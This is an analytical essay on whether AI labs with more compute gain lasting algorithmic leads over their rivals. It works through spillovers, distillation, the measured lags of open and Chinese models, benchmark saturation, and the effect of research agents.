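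The link from revenue to compute is easiest to observe. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Press reports said its quarterly spending on compute was expected to double from about $3 billion to $6 billion. The link from algorithms to revenue is weaker when findings spread to other labs, because customers can buy a rival product that uses the same ideas.

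To see how much spillovers matter, suppose one lab has ten times the experiment compute of another. If the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute is 0.67, as Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's spending, the larger lab puts in about 4.7 times as much effort (10^0.67). If the larger lab's algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, and the logarithm of a lab's yearly gain is proportional to its effort, the smaller lab's algorithms become about 1.26 times as efficient each year (3^(1/4.7)). If neither lab learned from the other, the larger lab's algorithms would be 2.4 times as efficient as the smaller lab's after one year and 13 times after three.

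Now suppose that every finding reaches the smaller lab after four months. Its algorithms are then never more than four months behind, and the larger lab's private lead is worth

(yearly progress)^(delay in months ÷ 12)

in compute. That comes to 3^(4/12), or about 1.4×. If algorithms improve 10× a year, it comes to about 2.2×. The lead stays at that level however many years pass.

| Delay before the rival can use a finding | Lead if algorithms improve 3× a year | Lead if they improve 10× a year |
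|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| 4 months | 1.4× | 2.2× |
| 7 months | 1.9× | 3.8× |
| 12 months | 3× | 10× |

With a four-month delay, the larger lab's algorithmic lead is 1.4× to 2.2×, which raises its advantage in effective compute from ten times to between 14 and 22 times. Most of the gap still comes from hardware. The larger lab's extra research effort determines how fast both labs improve but hardly affects the gap between them. If the smaller lab also makes its own discoveries, and the larger lab learns them four months later, the algorithmic lead falls to about 1.3× or 1.8×.

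The example's elasticity of 0.67 may not hold over a tenfold difference. Its rates of 3× and 10× a year are estimates for the whole field, and nobody outside the labs knows how much of that progress any one lab makes alone. The example also leaves out knowledge that may never reach the smaller lab, such as how to keep a very large training run stable, and scale-dependent innovations, which would help that lab less even if it learned them immediately. The lab that releases a better model first may also win customers who stay after its rivals catch up.

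If an idea becomes visible only when the leader releases a model, a rival that understood it the same day would still need time to train its own model. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho assumes this training takes three months. Adding the four months for working out the method gives the seven-month delay in the table.

### How findings reach rivals

Reading published papers is the cheapest way for labs to learn from each other, but it helps both sides. A compute-poor lab can read Google's papers, and Google can read DeepSeek's, which are often more detailed. Ho points out in Epoch AI's essay that the big labs still follow the academic literature. Papers narrow the gap only if compute-poor labs learn more from compute-rich labs than the reverse, and the largest American labs now publish little about their best models.

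Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. Some have gone from OpenAI to Mistral AI, a smaller French developer, but many more leave universities for rich companies. Rich labs also pay more. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. He guesses that this helps explain why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Gossip also spreads more easily among people who live near each other, which probably helps the labs around San Francisco more than their distant competitors.

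Economists have measured spillovers in other industries. Ho cites a finding that when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent, a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. He doubts that an effect of this size could make up for a tenfold difference in compute, though he acknowledges that market value isn't directly comparable with algorithmic efficiency.

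A rival can also reconstruct a method from public hints. The best-documented case Ho discusses is the reconstruction of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Before DeepMind published the full method, a small academic team knew only its outline, including that a single network used attention and went from related protein sequences to a finished structure. Without knowing the detailed architecture or how DeepMind had trained the network, the team built its own system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release.

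RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with about 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2. Assuming its chips ran at 30 per cent of their peak speed, Ho estimates that it took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP to train, about half of AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10^21. A few academics with hints therefore achieved most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but a language-model developer that fell short of a rival by a similar margin would still be selling the weaker product.

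Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that R1 took roughly a tenth of o1's training compute. The o1 estimate is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and used little compute for the reasoning training. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, o1 has 142.7 in a table by Epoch AI, and the version of R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025 has 142.2 in a later edition.

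Ho compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has proved that something is possible, others put far more effort into doing it. He has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reasoning models working about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. But OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it, so it probably had the method to itself for longer than the four months between o1 and R1.

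AlphaFold 2 and o1 are also cases in which replication succeeded. Nobody outside the original lab knows which methods rivals failed to reconstruct.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a rival copy a model's abilities without learning how its developer produced them, and it helps followers more than leaders. In strict distillation, a smaller model is trained on the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders usually see only the finished answers, so they train on large numbers of those instead.

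DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs and published the results. The training used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in all. The scores below are percentages. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
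| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only severalfold on GPQA. Ho finds the difference suspicious because a lab can easily train a small model to do well on one kind of test.

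He therefore looked for examples in which the smaller model kept most of its abilities across many tests. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts for less than the full sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. On the ECI, GPT-5 leads GPT-5 mini by 4.4 points, roughly four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

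Ho guesses from these examples that distillation narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. If distillation saved a factor of 4, a tenfold hardware gap would shrink to 2.5×. A private algorithmic lead of 1.4× to 2.2× would widen it again to between 3.6× and 5.4×, assuming distillation had not already passed on some of that lead.

Data seems to be a smaller obstacle to catching up than expected. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Ho calculates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from 10 million exchanges, 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used for its distilled models. But a distilled model often knows fewer facts than its teacher and does worse on unfamiliar tests. A lab that wants strong reasoning in many settings probably also has to run large-scale reinforcement learning itself, which requires compute and experiments.

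### What the gaps have been

If algorithmic leads compounded, followers should have fallen steadily further behind. Epoch AI checked this for open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months in Epoch AI's earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025.

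| Comparison | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months, 7 points |
| Open and closed models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, 8 points |
| Chinese and American models, ECI | From 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open and closed models, cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

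The Chinese comparison comes from Epoch AI, which also found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 was American. The two most recent results appear on Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models*. In the furniture test, models use photographs to reason about how to assemble IKEA products. The leading open model in the cyber comparison was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

The later figures, which look worse for open models, cover particular skills, so they do not establish that the overall gap has grown. The average overall gap in early 2026 was 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11, which includes the earlier overall estimate of 7.

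Four months is a low estimate of the lag, because Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-runs of the scoring. When Epoch AI required the open model to have a higher central score, the lag rose to six months. Dividing a gap of 8 points by progress of 14 points a year also gives about seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 attributes part of the problem to labs releasing models in jumps, so that comparing a follower with the nearest leading model above or below it gives too long or too short a gap. He or she prefers to fit a smooth line to each group's progress and compare the lines.

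Open developers may also tune their models more to public benchmarks, which would make the models look closer to the frontier than they are. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects makes a similar criticism of another popular index and describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up". Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more impressed by open models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, they write that GLM 5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth, whereas nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

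Kimi K2.5 is an example of how quickly a lab with little compute can follow. Moonshot released it less than six months after GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that it took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about an eleventh of GPT-5's 6.6 × 10^25, and it scored 148.2 on the ECI against GPT-5's 150. Algorithmic progress of 10× a year would cut the compute needed by only about 3× in that time. Distillation or tuning to benchmarks could account for some of the rest. The comparison is uncertain, though, because Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and the two scores' margins of error overlap.

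### Why some measures show the gap closing

By other measures, the followers appear almost level. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's *2026 AI Index* put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. A gap that small could still reflect a lag of several months, because differences in percentage scores shrink as the scores approach their maximum.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) models a frontier developer, whose spending on training compute grows exponentially, and a developer whose spending stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and shared algorithms, so effective compute grows for both, but faster for the frontier developer. On any score with an upper limit, the two eventually converge because both approach the limit. On a score without an upper limit, the gap persists unless the score rises extremely slowly,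 more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

By their approximation for error rates, halving the error takes about 90 times the compute, so a developer with ten times its rival's effective compute makes about 30 per cent fewer errors. If the rival gets 10 per cent of the questions wrong, the leader gets 7 per cent wrong, and their scores differ by 3 points. When both have improved and the rival gets only 1 per cent wrong, the difference is 0.3 points, although the leader still has ten times the effective compute.

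The right measure depends on the use. A programmer who checks an agent's work after every short task will eventually find the leading model and the cheaper one equally good, as Fogelson and colleagues point out, but one who wants to delegate the longest possible task will keep noticing a difference. An index without a ceiling is better for judging whether a research lead compounds. Scores like the ECI rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, so the gap in points stays constant if the ratio of effective compute does, and grows if the ratio grows.

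### Leaders that changed places and rich labs that trailed

No company stayed at the top of the index for long. In Epoch AI's tables and its comparison of open and closed models, the highest score passed between companies at least six times from September 2024 to March 2026. Google took it from OpenAI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI took it back within about three weeks each time. Some of these changes are well within the margin of error, such as GPT-5.2's 0.3-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro. Still, neither company's lead grew over time. Since both have a great deal of compute, the changes are weaker evidence about whether a lab with little compute could join them.

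Anthropic's record fits the argument about compute less well. In both 2024 and 2025, Anthropic spent just over 40 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute, according to Epoch AI. Yet in February 2026, the two companies released models on the same day whose ECI scores differed by 0.6 points, so OpenAI's larger compute budget had not kept it clearly ahead.

Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s, while OpenAI rented the equivalent of about 1.7 million. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155.1 on the ECI, 2.6 points below a model OpenAI had released a month earlier. This comparison doesn't clearly show that a lab can be ahead with less compute, because Meta uses many of its chips to select posts and advertisements. Outside analysts estimated that about half of Meta's compute went to frontier AI in mid-2025,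 and Epoch AI thinks Meta's frontier lab probably had less compute than OpenAI.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released a month later, with 6.6 × 10^25. By these estimates, Grok 4 used about 7.6 times as much training compute, yet it scored 147.4, compared with 150 for GPT-5. The result could mean that OpenAI's better algorithms more than made up for its smaller training run. It could also support the argument that compute for experiments matters, because OpenAI had more than twice xAI's total compute at the end of 2025. xAI may have put a larger share of its compute into one training run, while OpenAI used more compute to find out how to train its model.

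In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. The chips went to the company with more demand for its models. Good models therefore help a lab get compute, as well as resulting from it, so comparing labs at one moment can make compute look more important to discovery than it is.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares many more developers. It uses training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separates the effects of training compute, general progress over time, and each developer's efficiency.

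DeepSeek used compute about 2.3 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. The estimate by Mertens and colleagues suggests that developers of larger models were less efficient, the opposite of what one would expect if large budgets led to lasting algorithmic leads. The estimated effect is large but too imprecise to distinguish from chance. Efficiency also varied within developers, with a developer's 90th-percentile model about 41 times as efficient as its 10th-percentile model.

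They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to training compute, and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to it. They argue that compute gives an advantage mainly by making larger models possible, which doesn't require a lead in algorithms.

This measure of efficiency is broad, though, because it includes gains from better data and from training on a stronger model's outputs. A developer that copies well can therefore appear to have secret techniques of its own. Small models tuned for tests like MMLU-Pro will also look efficient. Most of the data behind the measure predate the spread of reasoning models.

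### Why a steady lag is hard to interpret

A nearly constant lag could result from fast spillovers. If the leaders' discoveries always reach followers after about six months, followers stay about six months behind, whatever the difference in research budgets.

A steady ratio of compute could produce the same pattern. Suppose that two labs have equally good algorithms, that one has ten times the training compute, and that effective compute grows by a factor of g a year at both. The smaller lab reaches the larger lab's present level after

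ln(10) ÷ ln(g) years.

If training compute grows 4.1× a year and algorithms improve 3×, g is about 12 and the lag is 11 months. If algorithms improve 10× a year, g is 41 and the lag is about seven months. Ho favours an explanation of this kind in his essay for Epoch AI. He guesses that the gap in capabilities between American and Chinese labs has stayed similar because the gap in compute has not changed much. He is unsure, partly because training compute is made public more often than total budgets, and the gap in training compute has grown somewhat.

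The second explanation depends partly on the first. At an elasticity of 0.67, a lab working alone with a tenth of the experiment compute would improve its algorithms more slowly, and its lag would keep growing. The lag can stay constant only if findings spread or experiment compute matters much less than 0.67 implies. The compounding argument depends on a high return to experiments together with weak spillovers, and the record counts against that combination.

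The calculation also suggests that the leaders' private algorithmic lead has been small. A tenfold hardware gap would produce a lag of 7 to 11 months even if both sides had identical algorithms, but the measured lags average 3 to 7 months. Distillation may have offset an algorithmic lead, or the indexes may overstate the followers' capabilities. The gap in training compute may also be less than tenfold for some of the labs.

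### What could make a lead last longer

Spillovers could slow down if leading labs publish less and keep their staff. A delay of four months might then become a year, which in the table raises the lead from 1.4× to 3×, or from 2.2× to 10×. Secrecy among the leaders also makes copying one-sided, since they can still study every open model that their followers release. Some followers have become less open too. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and Meta, long the most prominent American advocate of open models, offered Muse Spark only through its own service. Baidu became more open in 2025, citing DeepSeek's example.

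Distillation depends on access to the leader's model. A lab that reserved its strongest model for its own staff or selected customers would lose revenue but make it hard for rivals to train on the model's outputs. Public comparisons would then understate its lead. Epoch AI warns that closed labs do not always release their most capable models.

The hardware gap could widen as well. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If those rates continued, OpenAI's compute advantage over a rival that grew only as fast as the world's stock would increase by about a third each year, or about 2.4× over three years. Chinese labs also face export controls and a domestic chip industry that lags behind, although they can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or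 three years and is less sure about later years. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that if the United States and its allies held a temporary lead, they might be able to make it durable, because AI systems would eventually help to build better AI systems. For that to happen, AI research agents must speed up research considerably, and the leader must have better agents, or many more of them, than its rivals do.

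Leading labs already run agents on a large scale. In August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. The company expects compute to limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease, which would favour labs with plenty of compute for both agents and experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, since the launch of coding agents, each additional ECI point in model capability has raised research productivity by about 9 per cent. They calculate that the gain per point would have to be at least 15 per cent for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, and they think the gain has been rising.

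A lab can gain an advantage well before that threshold. If the 9 per cent figure is right, a lab whose agents are 8 points better than its rival's, the average gap between closed and open models in early 2026, would have about twice the research productivity (1.09^8). The rival can avoid this disadvantage by renting the leader's agents, as long as the leader sells access to them. Restricting access would therefore stop the rival from distilling the leader's models and also leave it with weaker research tools.

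Faster research also makes a lead of a given length more valuable. If agents doubled the pace of algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale, from 3× a year to 9×, a four-month lead would give a 2.1× advantage instead of 1.4×. But agents might also shorten the lead by helping followers reconstruct and test methods. In April 2026, Ho judged the leaders' gains from using their own models in research to be "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years.
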